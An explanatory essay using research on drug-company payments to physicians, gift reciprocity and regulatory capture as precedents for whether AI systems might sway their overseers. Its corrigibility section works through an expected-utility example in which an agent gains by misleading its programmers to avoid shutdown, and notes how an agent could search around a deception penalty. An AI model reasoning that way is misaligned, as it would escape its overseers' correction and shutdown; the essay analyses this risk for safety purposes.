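# Drug Marketing to Physicians and Regulatory Capture as Precedents for AI Influence on Its Overseers

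## What drug marketing, regulation and AI oversight have in common

Drug companies market their products to physicians to influence what physicians prescribe. Regulated firms deal for years with the officials who regulate them, and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry's own actions steer regulation toward the industry and away from the public interest. Researchers have studied drug marketing and regulatory capture for decades. Their findings bear on the newer AI safety question of whether an AI system could shape the judgement of its overseers, the people who evaluate, approve, correct or restrict it.

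In an ordinary case of drug marketing, a company's sales representative brings lunch to a clinic. The physician's share costs less than $35, and while they eat, the representative describes a cancer drug, goes over a recent trial and answers a question about side effects. Nobody proposes a deal. Some weeks later, the physician sees a patient who could reasonably take any of several similar drugs and chooses the one from the lunch, and the patient never learns that the lunch took place.

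Such visits are called detailing, and they are routine. In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) linked the prescribing records of more than 20,000 US physicians who treat cancer to Open Payments, the public database in which drug and device companies must report what they give to physicians. Of the cancer-drug payments they could link, 97% were meals and 90% were worth less than $35. Two thirds of the physicians received at least one such payment between 2014 and 2018. The contact often recurs. In 29% of cases where a company paid a physician in connection with a particular drug, it did so six or more times.

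### Three roles

In the case of the lunch, the physician decides what to prescribe, the patient lives with the decision, and the drug company is the interested party, meaning that it gains or loses by the decision and has contact with the person who makes it. The patient can't easily check whether the lunch influenced that decision. Anyone can search Open Payments, but a patient would have to think of looking, and an entry for a $20 meal would not show which drug the physician would otherwise have chosen.

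A regulator's position is similar. A bank supervisor or drug reviewer makes decisions on behalf of depositors or patients, but deals repeatedly with the firm under review over applications, inspections and requests for data. Much of what the official knows about the firm comes from the firm itself. This is information dependence, which means relying on the party being judged for the facts needed to judge it. The public sees the ruling but rarely the records it was based on.

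With AI, the overseer may be an engineer who decides whether a model is ready for release, or an outside evaluator. The decision affects the model's users and, if the model is dangerous, everyone else, but they can check very little. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this redaction, so readers know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

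Overseers can be short of facts too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. This was not an isolated encounter, since Anthropic had also taken part, with Google, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

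In these cases the interested party is a company, and companies have long lobbied or bargained with their evaluators. Influence by the AI system itself is a separate matter. A company can press for the release of a model that sways nobody, and a model could in principle sway its own company's engineers against the company's interest. The system does have contact with its overseers, often more than any sales representative has with a physician, because people who evaluate a model may also use it all day to write code and summarise results. It can even contribute to its own assessment, as in the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such contact is not evidence of influence, and it would take a separate argument to show that an AI system gains or loses by its overseers' decisions in a sense that makes it an interested party.

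### Corrigibility and the ban on manipulation

AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Under the original definition, in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a corrigible system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

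The ban on manipulation exists because a person has to decide to press the shutdown button. A system that talks its operator out of pressing the button escapes correction just as surely as one that disables it.

Soares and colleagues argue that most goals would give a system a reason to do this. They consider an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected score on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Under almost any such function the agent scores more if it keeps running, so shutdown counts as a loss. Some invented numbers make the point. Say the agent scores 100 if it keeps running and 20 if its programmers shut it down, and they are as likely to do one as the other. Its expected score is 60. Now give it a way of misleading the programmers that costs 5 points of useful work but cuts the chance of shutdown to 30%. The expected score becomes 0.7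 × 95 + 0.3 × 20, or 72.5, and the agent misleads them. In general, manipulation pays when

δ × (v − c) > p × χ

where v is the score for running on after the manipulation, c the score for shutdown, δ the added chance of staying on, p the chance of staying on without manipulating, and χ the cost of the manipulation.

One possible fix is to raise c, the shutdown score, until the agent gains nothing by misleading the programmers. If c is 100, misleading them yields 96.5, while leaving them alone yields 100. But if c is too high, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by alarming the programmers on purpose. Balancing the scores removes the incentive to mislead in this simple model, but Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. They also saw little value in adding a penalty for deception, because an agent that still had the incentive would search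 for ways to affect people's beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception missed. They wanted a system that never ran that search.

This result is about idealised agents. Today's language models do not explicitly maximise a known utility function, so the theorem gives a reason to look for manipulation in them but does not establish that any of them manipulates. The requirement has nonetheless been adopted in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to influence its overseers only by legitimate means. Claude may disagree openly, even strongly, but may not lie or sabotage. An entry on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment, puts special weight on deception about any properties of the system that might lead its operators to modify it.

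It is harder to say where legitimate influence ends. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that it is a red flag if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out. The lunch would probably pass this test, since the physician knows who paid for it and may well be glad of it. The patient is the one with grounds to be upset, and a test that covers only the influencer and the person influenced can miss the person affected by the decision.

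### Influence and distortion

Soares and colleagues noticed that an action can make shutdown less likely without being manipulative. In their example, an agent takes extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that the agent is corrigible too. The programmers then change their decision about shutdown for a good reason.

An interested party influences a decision when the person making it would otherwise have decided differently. The influence is a distortion only when it moves the decision away from better-informed judgement, which is what the same person would decide with the relevant facts and without the interested party's influence. Suppose a company promotes drug A, and four patients see a physician who has always prescribed its older rival, drug B.

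| Patient | Choice without the lunch | Choice after the lunch | Better-informed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced and better | B | A | A |
| Influenced and worse | B | A | B |
| Uninfluenced and good | B | B | B |
| Uninfluenced and bad | B | B | A |

The patient in the top row has weak kidneys, and the representative happened to mention a trial in which A was safer for such people. The next patient has healthy kidneys and would do as well on B, which is cheaper, but the physician prescribes A because the lunch brought it to mind. For the third patient B is right, and the physician prescribes it as usual. The last patient should have had A because of an interaction with another medicine, but the representative never mentioned the interaction and the physician had not read about it, so the physician prescribed B out of habit.

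Only the patient with healthy kidneys suffers a distortion. The bottom row is a mistake that no interested party caused, so a ban on sales visits would not help that patient, and it would leave the patient with weak kidneys worse off. Judging whether influence does harm therefore requires the right-hand column as well as the other two. Researchers cannot observe that column directly, so they have to use substitutes such as treatment guidelines or patient survival, each of which has its own faults.

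### How researchers measure influence

Even the first column cannot be observed for any real patient, since the physician either had the lunch or did not. Researchers have to estimate it from groups, but comparing physicians who take meals with those who do not is misleading because companies target particular physicians, preferring those who already prescribe a lot. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, found that payments for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, went to physicians with many professional connections. If physicians who take meals prescribe twice as much of a drug as their colleagues, they may have done so before they took any meals. The same problem arises in regulation, since a firm that hires a former official may have picked one who was already friendly. Studies often fail to account for targeting. A 2021 review that Carey and colleagues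 cite covered 36 studies of financial incentives and prescribing, and more than half of them made no allowance for it.

An event study avoids much of this problem by comparing the same person's decisions just before and just after a dated event, such as a paid meal. Suppose a physician writes 20 prescriptions a month for a drug before a paid lunch and 22 after it, while physicians who had no lunch go from 10 to 11 over the same months. Comparing them only after the lunch gives a gap of 11. The event study instead subtracts the other physicians' rise of 1 from this physician's rise of 2, and estimates the lunch's influence at 1 prescription a month.

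For each physician and cancer drug, Carey and colleagues tracked monthly spending on the drug before and after the first recorded payment that followed at least twelve months without one. They controlled for the physician's usual level of prescribing for the drug and for anything that changed its use among all physicians at once, such as an expiring patent. With these controls, spending rose about 4% over the year after the payment, starting in the month it was made.

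In *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, Miller (2023) points out that the months before an event work as a kind of placebo test. A lunch cannot affect prescriptions written before it, so an apparent effect in those months must have another cause. Carey and colleagues found no such effect. Before the payment, prescribing followed the same trend among physicians who were about to receive one as among those who never did.

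The method still assumes that without the lunch, prescribing in the two groups would have continued in parallel, which no one can test directly. A physician already thinking of switching to a drug might invite the representative in to discuss it, in which case the lunch would not have caused all of the later jump in prescriptions. The method could also underestimate the lunch's effect. Agha and Zeltzer examined how a payment's influence spreads from the recipient to colleagues, and if some of those colleagues are in the comparison group, the measured difference between the groups will be too small. Because the meal and the sales talk happen together, the timing of the lunch also cannot be used to separate the effect of the food from the effect of the information.

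The requirement of twelve months without a payment excludes the physicians for whom companies buy meals most often. Carey and colleagues say their results apply best to occasional marketing, so the results do not establish what years of steady contact do.

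## How much payments and meals change prescribing

Physicians who accept payments or meals from a drug company prescribe more of its drugs than physicians who do not. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies of this association, identified by searching the literature up to September 2020. The studies contained 101 separate analyses, and 89 of them found the association. In 30 studies every analysis found it, while in the other six some analyses found it and some found no association.

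Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of US physicians received at least one such payment, and more than 80% did in some specialties, including medical oncology and urology, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020), a news summary from the American College of Physicians.

It is harder to work out how much of the extra prescribing the payments cause. Mitchell and colleagues judged that 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias. They still thought the link was probably causal, because all nine studies that checked the timing found that prescribing rose after the payments, and all 25 that checked for a dose-response relationship found that more or larger payments went with more prescribing.

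The dose-response finding does not by itself show that payments change prescribing. Representatives who focus on the physicians who already prescribe a drug most will visit them more often and spend more on them, so larger payments would go with heavier prescribing even if the payments had no effect. A jump in prescribing just after a payment is stronger evidence, because choosing physicians by their past prescribing would not explain the timing. Publication bias is also possible, since researchers who found no association may not have published their results.

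### One cheap meal

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 physicians who treated patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and people with disabilities. It examines four brand-name drugs, each of which competes with similar drugs in its class. Companies had made 63,524 payments related to these drugs, and 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had accepted a single meal prescribed the promoted drug at a higher rate than those who had accepted none.

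| Drug | Used for | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio for one meal | Share this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. The odds ratio compares these odds for physicians who had one meal and physicians who had none. The last column is a rough conversion of this ratio, starting from the average share. The University of California, San Francisco, where most of the team worked, announced in *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016) that physicians who had one meal were up to twice as likely to prescribe the brand. That is right for desvenlafaxine,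 but the doubling is from about 6 prescriptions in every 1,000 to about 13.

This was a cross-sectional study, which compares different people over a single period, and the period makes the difficulty plain. Open Payments began in August 2013, so the meals date from August to December, while the prescriptions cover the whole of 2013. Seven of the twelve months of prescribing came before the first recorded meal. A physician who had prescribed a lot of nebivolol since January and had lunch with the company in November would count towards the association, although the lunch could not have caused most of those prescriptions. (The same physician might have had an unrecorded lunch in February, but nobody can tell.)

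DeJong and colleagues adjusted for each physician's total prescribing, specialty and practice setting. But a representative can also choose physicians because they already like nebivolol, and these adjustments would not account for that. DeJong and colleagues described their finding only as an association.

### Following the same physician over time

An event study gives stronger evidence of causation, and Colleen Carey, who led the cancer-drug study described earlier, had already run one on hundreds of drugs. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020; working paper revised in 2021) linked Open Payments to the prescriptions of a random fifth of the patients in Medicare's drug insurance from 2013 to 2015. The data covered 574 promoted drugs, and the main analysis followed 492,767 physicians month by month.

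Companies targeted physicians who already prescribed more of their drugs. Before a company made any payments related to a drug, the physicians it would later pay prescribed 9% more of that drug, measured by spending, than physicians it never paid.

To remove this gap, Carey, Lieber and Miller gave every combination of physician and drug its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect. In simplified form their model is

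y = a(physician, drug) + b(drug, month) + β(months since first payment) + error

where y is how much of the drug the physician prescribes in a month. The term a is that physician's usual level for that drug. The term b absorbs whatever changes a drug's use among all physicians in a given month, such as a television campaign. That leaves β, which measures how far paid physicians depart from their own baselines at each point before and after the first payment, compared with physicians who received none. The full model also controls for payments from competing drugs.

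β showed no systematic trend in the twelve months before the payment, which serve as the placebo test, and began to rise in the month of the payment.

| Outcome per physician and drug | Monthly average | Average rise in the year after first payment | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients taking the drug | 1.30 | 0.024 | 1.8% |
| Days of medicine supplied | 56 | 0.84 | 1.5% |
| Spending | $230 | $17.64 | 7.6% |

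The averages are low partly because the data include only one in five Medicare drug-plan patients. The number of patients rose gradually because physicians mostly start people on a drug at appointments. It returned to its original level after about nine months. Spending rose by a larger percentage than the number of patients because drugs costing more than $225 per patient per month accounted for most of the effect.

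The figure for spending also depends on which physicians are included. The first version of the paper (2020) estimated a rise of $9 a month, just under 4%. It included physicians whose first recorded payment came as early as January 2014, only five months after the database opened, and some of them had presumably been receiving meals from the company for years. The revision requires twelve months without a recorded payment before the first one. Adding the earlier-paid physicians back lowered the estimated rise over the first six months from about $12 a month to about $7. The paper describes the two sets of results as very similar, but the drop is what one would expect if a new relationship with a company changes prescribing more than another meal in an existing one.

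Studies of single drugs or classes have tended to find larger effects. Carey, Lieber and Miller compare their result with estimates of 14% for the antipsychotic Seroquel, 10% for small payments connected with anticoagulants, and 73% for the effect of meals on cardiologists' prescribing of statins, which lower cholesterol. These studies differ in drugs, years and methods, and nobody has fully reconciled them. Some of the spread may come from a subtler kind of targeting. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) found that companies promoting cardiovascular drugs seek out physicians who respond strongly to promotion. In that case, even a perfect estimate of a lunch's effect on the physicians who get one would overstate its effect on a physician picked at random.

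The size of a payment seems to matter little. When Carey, Lieber and Miller kept only payments of $20 or less, spending rose by about $11 a month in the first half-year and $22 a month after that, compared with $12 and $23 for payments of all sizes. In the first version of their paper, they argued that this fits badly with a simple trade of prescriptions for money, because a physician who was selling prescriptions would be unlikely to accept so little. There is less evidence on large payments because they are rare. Agha and Zeltzer, however, estimated a 65% rise after large payments in their anticoagulant study, so it is too early to say that size never matters.

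### Generics and drug quality

Carey, Lieber and Miller also looked for two kinds of harm to patients. The first would occur if physicians, out of loyalty to a company, kept patients on its brand-name drug after the patent expired and other firms began selling generic copies. Generics contain the same active ingredient and usually cost patients less, so these physicians would be serving the company at their patients' expense.

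Five major drugs lost patent protection during the study, among them the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. Each drug's generic share is the days of generic supply divided by all days of supply of that molecule. Abilify's generic share rose from zero in April 2015 to about 70% six months later. Physicians who had taken payments for the brand switched their patients to generics at least as fast as those who had not. In four of the five cases they seemed to switch faster, although the difference was generally too small to distinguish from chance.

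This is only partly reassuring. Pharmacists can often substitute the generic, and in some states the law requires it, which would hide some of physicians' reluctance to switch. Companies had also cut their payments sharply by the time the generics arrived, so the test shows little about what physicians would do while the meals continued. And a company can move patients to another product before the patent expires. According to the paper's first version, paid physicians tended to move patients to an extended-release form of a drug that had lost its patent. The new form was still under patent and cost considerably more, and such forms commonly improve only convenience.

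The other possible harm was a shift to less effective drugs. With a medical student's help, the researchers collected one efficacy figure for every drug in three classes. The figure was the percentage reduction in LDL cholesterol for statins, the fall in systolic pressure for a group of blood-pressure drugs, and the improvement on a standard symptom scale for antipsychotics. They averaged these figures across each physician's prescriptions in a class, weighted by days of treatment. Rosuvastatin scores 52.4 and atorvastatin 42.6, so a physician who prescribes equal days of each scores 47.5.

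This average barely changed after a payment, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. The first version of the paper reported a statistically significant decline that was too small to matter clinically. So the payments did not push physicians toward drugs that are plainly worse on average. But the measure gives a drug the same score for every patient, so the score does not fall if a physician gives rosuvastatin to someone who would have done just as well on a cheaper statin or who did not need a statin at all.

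### Physicians who respond more, and some who may respond less

An average rise of a few percent could mean that nearly every physician shifts slightly or that a few shift a lot. In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente (2022) tried to estimate each physician's response to payments separately. They studied diabetes drugs in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont between 2014 and 2017, with a final sample of 1,720 physicians. Vermont has banned most gifts, including free meals, since 2009. In the other two states, about 16% of physicians received at least one payment, and the median paid physician received three a year, worth $30 in total.

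The study's main method first predicts how much money each physician would receive and how much they would prescribe, based on characteristics such as their specialty, patients, location, and payments to nearby colleagues. It then compares these predictions with what actually happened. If physicians who received more money than predicted also tended to write more brand-name prescriptions than predicted, that would suggest that payments affect prescribing. To find out which physicians respond most, the study also used a causal forest, a machine-learning technique that repeatedly divides physicians into groups of similar people and estimates the effect of payments within each group.

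The working paper shows how much targeting can inflate the apparent effect of payments. Without controls, a $10 payment was associated with 1.9 extra brand-name prescriptions. The figure was 0.95 with controls and about 0.8 with the more flexible method, so differences between the physicians accounted for more than half of the original association. The remaining effect was a 4.8% rise in brand-name prescribing for the average payment.

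Individual estimates ranged from 2% to 11%. The best predictor of a strong response was the share of a physician's patients with a low-income subsidy, which covers most of what they would otherwise pay for drugs. The total value of the payments a physician received did not predict it. A plausible explanation is that physicians hold back from prescribing brand-name drugs when the patient has to bear the cost. DeJong noted in the UCSF announcement that Medicare patients at the time typically paid $40 to $80 a month for a brand-name drug and $1 for a generic. With the subsidy, taxpayers cover most of that difference instead of the patient.

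In the published version, *The cost of influence* (2024), each dollar a physician received led to about $23 of extra drug spending, down from $30 in the working paper. The ratio is striking partly because the payments are so small. All the diabetes-related payments in the Maine and New Hampshire sample came to $27,239 over four years, which at $30 to the dollar means about $820,000 in added costs. Newham and Valente had only yearly data, so unlike Carey, Lieber and Miller they could not check whether prescribing changed in the month a physician received a meal. Their result therefore depends more heavily on their having measured everything that companies use to choose physicians. They tested how much an unmeasured difference might change the result and concluded that one was unlikely to overturn it.

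Physicians may also differ in how altruistic they are. In *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, Huang, Li and Basu measured altruism in an experiment with 267 US cardiologists and primary care physicians. In each of 25 rounds, a physician divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Giving up a dollar might give the stranger three dollars in one round and fifty cents in another. The experimenters paid out one round at random, so the physicians had a reason to take every choice seriously.

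The researchers used these choices to estimate α, the weight each physician puts on their own payoff. A physician with an α of 0 cares only about the stranger, one with an α of 1 cares only about themselves, and one with an α of 0.5 cares about both equally. The researchers classed a physician as altruistic if α was below 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Only 48 physicians, or 18%, met this standard.

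The altruistic physicians averaged 8 drug company payments a year, against 18 for the others, and 31% of them received none between 2014 and 2019, compared with 18% of the rest. A year after a company first paid them in connection with a drug, the non-altruistic physicians' annual spending on that drug had risen by $1,651, while the altruistic physicians' had fallen by $3,426. The gap was widest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, where one product can often replace another. Both altruistic and non-altruistic cardiologists prescribed more of the heart drugs that companies promoted to them, perhaps because they had learned something useful about drugs with few substitutes.

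The study gives fair evidence that the increase in prescribing is concentrated among less altruistic physicians, but much weaker evidence that altruistic ones cut back. Only 69% of the 48 altruistic physicians received any payment, so the estimated fall in their prescribing rests on at most 33 people and on 624 yearly observations of particular physicians and drugs. In the full sample, altruistic physicians were already prescribing more and more of a drug before the first payment, either because companies sought out physicians whose prescribing was rising or because such physicians were more willing to accept payments. The finding that the two groups responded in opposite ways comes from a narrower comparison, limited to physicians and drugs linked by a payment at some point, where no significant earlier trend remained. When Huang and colleagues reanalyzed the full sample, allowing for earlier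 trends to continue, the altruistic physicians' response was no longer statistically significant, but the non-altruistic physicians' increase remained.

### A 4% shift, seen from close up and from far away

Suppose a physician writes 300 prescriptions a year for a drug, and lunches with the company raise this by 4%, which is 12 more a year, or one a month. Prescriptions also vary with who happens to fall ill. If patients turn up at random, one year's total will typically differ from the next by about 25 even without the lunches, so the physician, looking back over the year, would have no way of noticing an extra 12. Someone with only this physician's records would need about 17 years of them from before the lunches and another 17 from after to be reasonably confident that anything had changed.

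Together, 10,000 such physicians write 120,000 extra prescriptions a year. Random variation partly cancels out across so many people, so their combined total typically changes by only about 2,500 from year to year. The effect, which was invisible in one physician's record, is now almost fifty times as large as that variation. If each extra prescription costs $200 more than the alternative, it adds $24 million a year to spending.

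In the published version of their paper, Newham and Valente estimate that a national ban on gifts would reduce diabetes drug costs by 2%. They report that Medicare's drug plans spent $17.6 billion on diabetes treatment in 2017, so a 2% reduction for Medicare alone would be about $350 million a year.

Drug companies make these sales visits because the extra sales appear to exceed the cost. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that one more visit costs $213, including an $18 payment to the physician. Physicians receive an average of 2.8 payments in the year starting with their first, so the company spends about $596 on each physician. In the study's data, each physician's patients then account for $235 of extra spending. But the data cover a fifth of Medicare drug-plan patients, and Medicare's plans make up about 30% of the retail market. Scaling up for both and subtracting 22% for rebates gives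 roughly $3,050 in extra sales per physician, a return of about 412% on the cost of the visits. Carey, Lieber and Miller call the calculation speculative, and it leaves out the cost of making the drug. Even if the true return were a quarter of their estimate, the company would recover the cost of the visits.

### The gift, the conversation and the relationship

All of these studies measure contact by recorded payments, and as with the cancer drugs, the food and the sales talk usually come together. When prescribing rises afterwards, the physician may have felt obliged to return a favour, learned something about the drug, or just had its name in mind.

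The finding that $20 lunches work about as well as payments in general is evidence against companies buying prescriptions outright. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, because a small gift can create a sense of obligation, and the talk that comes with it may be the same whatever the meal costs. The way the effect fades doesn't settle the question either, because people forget facts as well as favours. In the first version of their paper, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that spending on a drug fell by about $10 a month in the second half-year after a competitor also paid the physician. That could be because the competitor's representative made a better argument or because they had bought the physician lunch more recently.

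The split that Huang and colleagues report between altruistic and non-altruistic physicians is a little more informative, because the two groups would have no obvious reason to respond differently if they responded only to facts about the drugs. Yet altruistic physicians might draw a different conclusion from the same facts, for example by giving more weight to a high price. They might also cut back because Open Payments makes the lunch public and they dislike how it looks.

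Open Payments doesn't record visits without a gift or the free samples that representatives leave behind. The estimated effect of a lunch is therefore too high if physicians who take lunches also get more of these unrecorded visits, and too low if the visits go mainly to physicians in the comparison group. The estimate for one payment also usually includes the effects of several, since the follow-up visits fall within the same year. Carey, Lieber and Miller state that their figures measure the first payment together with everything that follows it over those months. A physician who had one lunch and never saw the representative again might have responded quite differently.

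## How sales visits persuade physicians who think themselves immune

Payment records can't show whether a physician prescribes more after a lunch because of the food or the sales talk. The representative may also have learned what approach this physician responds to, or a respected colleague may have started using the drug. In a laboratory, researchers can give someone a gift without the sales talk or these other influences.

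### Returning a favour

*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) reports an experiment with students in Munich. In each of 20 rounds, one student, the decision maker, chose between two products for another student, the client. The decision maker earned 20 tokens a round whatever they chose, and had instructions to choose what was best for the client. Each product had two possible payoffs, each equally likely. For example, one product might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens, and the other 3 or 17. Two more students played the producers. The producer whose product the decision maker chose received 16 tokens, and the other received nothing.

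Before the choice, one producer could either keep a spare token or give it to the decision maker, who would then receive two. The producers did not yet know what their products would pay, so a gift could not signal quality. They never learned which product the decision maker chose, and everyone had new, anonymous partners in the next round, so the decision maker gained nothing by favouring the giver.

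| Value of the giver's product to the client | Chosen when no gifts were possible | Chosen after a gift | Chosen after the producer kept the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens better on average | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Equal on average | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 tokens worse on average | Under 10% | 47% | Almost never |
| 6 tokens worse on average | Under 10% | 49% | Almost never |
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

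When the giver's product was 6 tokens worse, the rival product was better for any client, whatever their attitude to risk. Decision makers still chose the giver's product nearly half the time. They chose it about as often when it was only 2 tokens worse, so the size of the client's loss seems to have made little difference. The size of the loss made a large difference when decision makers were buying for themselves. In that version of the experiment, they chose the product that was 6 tokens worse less than 5% of the time, with or without a gift.

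Malmendier and Schmidt explain this with a model in which people care somewhat about one another's earnings, and a gift makes the recipient care more about the giver. In simplified form, the decision maker chooses the giver's product when

16 × (g − r) > c × d

where g, r and c are the weights the decision maker puts on the earnings of the giver, the rival producer and the client, and d is how many tokens the client loses. Without a gift, g equals r, the left side is zero and the client gets the better product. Suppose a gift raises g to 0.5 while r and c stay at 0.3. The left side is now 3.2. A loss of 6 tokens to the client counts for only 1.8, so the giver wins. People buying for themselves count their own tokens in full, so the same loss counts for 6 and the giver loses. A loss of 2 tokens would still be worth bearing, and the students did favour givers with their own money when the difference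 was small.

Almost all of the decision makers strongly agreed that the producer was trying to influence them with the gift, and 15 of the 24 admitted that the gift had strongly affected their decisions. Of those 15, ten said they liked the gift-giving producer more than the other one, eight thought the giver deserved the sale, and only three felt obliged to buy.

When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the size of the gift, decision makers chose the giver's product less often, in 50% of cases instead of 68%. They suggest that people expect a gift that would benefit them a lot, and feel less warmth about a gift they expected. This result fits the finding that $20 lunches change prescribing about as much as drug company payments in general.

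These figures all come from the working paper and are based on the choices of few people, 24 in the rounds with gifts and 12 in the comparison without. The abstract of the published study, *You Owe Me* (2017), again reports a strong response to small gifts. That study drew on 740 students in all, according to the American Economic Association's summary, also titled *You owe me* (2017). Students playing for tokens still have much less at stake than a physician with a sick patient. The experiment is good evidence that a gift can influence a decision without any sales talk, but it can't show how much of the rise in prescribing after a lunch is due to the food.

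### Gifts and bribes

In a bribe, an official and a briber agree to exchange a decision for money, and each needs some way to hold the other to the bargain. The Munich gift had no terms, and the giver could not find out whether it had worked.

Schmidt gave the AEA an example from childhood. Schmidt's father worked for a chemical company that sold fertiliser and pesticides to farmers, who relied on representatives of a kind of cooperative to choose the products. The company brought those representatives to Cologne for the carnival and put them up in a hotel. Schmidt called this "not a direct bribe". The guests promised nothing and could still order from a competitor, so there was no bargain for an investigator to uncover, and the guests could accept the trip with a clear conscience.

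Drug marketing falls somewhere between the Munich gift and a bribe. The company can find out what each physician prescribes and adjust its gifts to match. In *Following the Script* (2007), Adriane Fugh-Berman, a physician who researches drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari, a former sales representative, report that many prescribers get pens and mugs, while heavy prescribers get silk ties or golf bags. Physicians can notice the terms without anyone stating them. Ahari believed that in his job "everything is for sale and everything is an exchange", although some physicians wanted friendship or convincing data in return.

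### Facts chosen by the company

Many physicians also want the information that representatives bring. Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite a survey of 2,608 practising physicians in which 74% called this information very or somewhat useful. Only 9% called it very accurate, while 72% called it somewhat accurate. Physicians who listen despite such doubts usually believe they can correct for the slant. One of the general practitioners interviewed for *GPs’ perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* (2021) described having "a filter" for the bias in presentations, and another assumed that representatives talk about "all the good trials".

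Such a filter is unreliable because the right correction depends on what the representative left out. Suppose a representative accurately describes six trials, each of which found a 10-point improvement. If the company ran ten trials and the other four found nothing, the average improvement is 6 points. If it ran thirty and the other twenty-four found nothing, the average is 2. A wary physician who halves every claim would estimate 5 points in both cases, which is roughly right in the first and far too high in the second. The physician can't tell from what the representative said which case applies.

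Someone with time could look up the missing trials. Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues (2026), in *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, interviewed 13 US physicians who treat patients with devices such as brain stimulators. One, who also does research, sympathized with private practitioners who lack the training to evaluate studies and find only the company's "glossy, pretty stuff" easy to read.

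Physicians depend on companies for information more with devices than with drugs, because the company's staff help run the equipment. Another of the 13 said that a physician is not an engineer and can't function without the representatives. This dependence can help patients, and one surgeon valued representatives' advice on where to cut because they had watched several times as many of these operations. But the advice can also be wrong. A physician had heard that one manufacturer's trainers told new users not to worry about ear protection during magnetic brain stimulation, though all the treatment guidelines call for it. The physician who mentioned engineers also wished they had known before starting how badly the treatment's failures would affect patients. About a third of patients do not respond to it, and the physician doubted that companies were open about who those patients were.

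Physicians do not seem to become more suspicious of drug companies' information as they grow familiar with the companies. *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion* (2025) surveyed the same physicians 13 years apart and found that they had become more confident in industry information about drugs, though also more worried about marketing's effect on trust in medicine. Many had finished their training between the surveys, so their growing confidence and worry may reflect seniority rather than a broader change in attitudes over those years.

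### Familiar names and free samples

Fugh-Berman and Ahari argue that pens, notepads and mugs, which stay within reach, keep the drug's name in the physician's mind. This effect differs from reciprocity because it doesn't depend on feeling indebted to a giver, as few physicians would for a pen. A poster on the wall could have the same effect. When *All Gifts Large and Small* (Katz, Caplan and Merz, 2003) reviewed the ethics of industry gifts, professional guidelines prohibited large gifts but expressly allowed pens, notepads and coffee, despite considerable evidence from social science that gifts of negligible value can influence people.

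A free sample is both a gift and a reminder. Representatives supply samples only of the most promoted drugs, which are usually the most expensive, and Fugh-Berman and Ahari report that a patient who starts on a sample almost always goes on to a prescription for the same drug. Continuing is often sensible, since the patient is already doing well on the drug, but it means the drug was chosen before anyone compared the alternatives. Companies do not want physicians to use samples for a poor patient's whole course of treatment, because that replaces sales. One industry programme for tracking samples aimed to identify prescribers who had received too many and "take corrective action immediately".

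A physician's familiarity with a device can become a skill. Three companies make deep brain stimulators, each with its own programming system. One physician told Parsons and colleagues that neurologists choose mainly by which software they trained on and feel comfortable with. Company representatives had provided training to 11 of the 13 physicians interviewed. A patient may well be safer with a physician who knows the device, so this preference isn't simply bias, even though it benefits the company that offers the most training.

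### A different approach for each physician

In the mid-2000s, US data firms bought prescription records from pharmacies. The records left out patients' names, but the firms identified the physicians through a database licensed from the American Medical Association. The largest firm had records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled in community pharmacies. Drug sales representatives could look up how many prescriptions a physician wrote for a drug and its competitors, and how that changed over time. Drug companies ranked physicians from one to ten by how much they prescribed, and industry articles proposed further categories, such as "hidden gems", who prescribe little but might respond to effective marketing.

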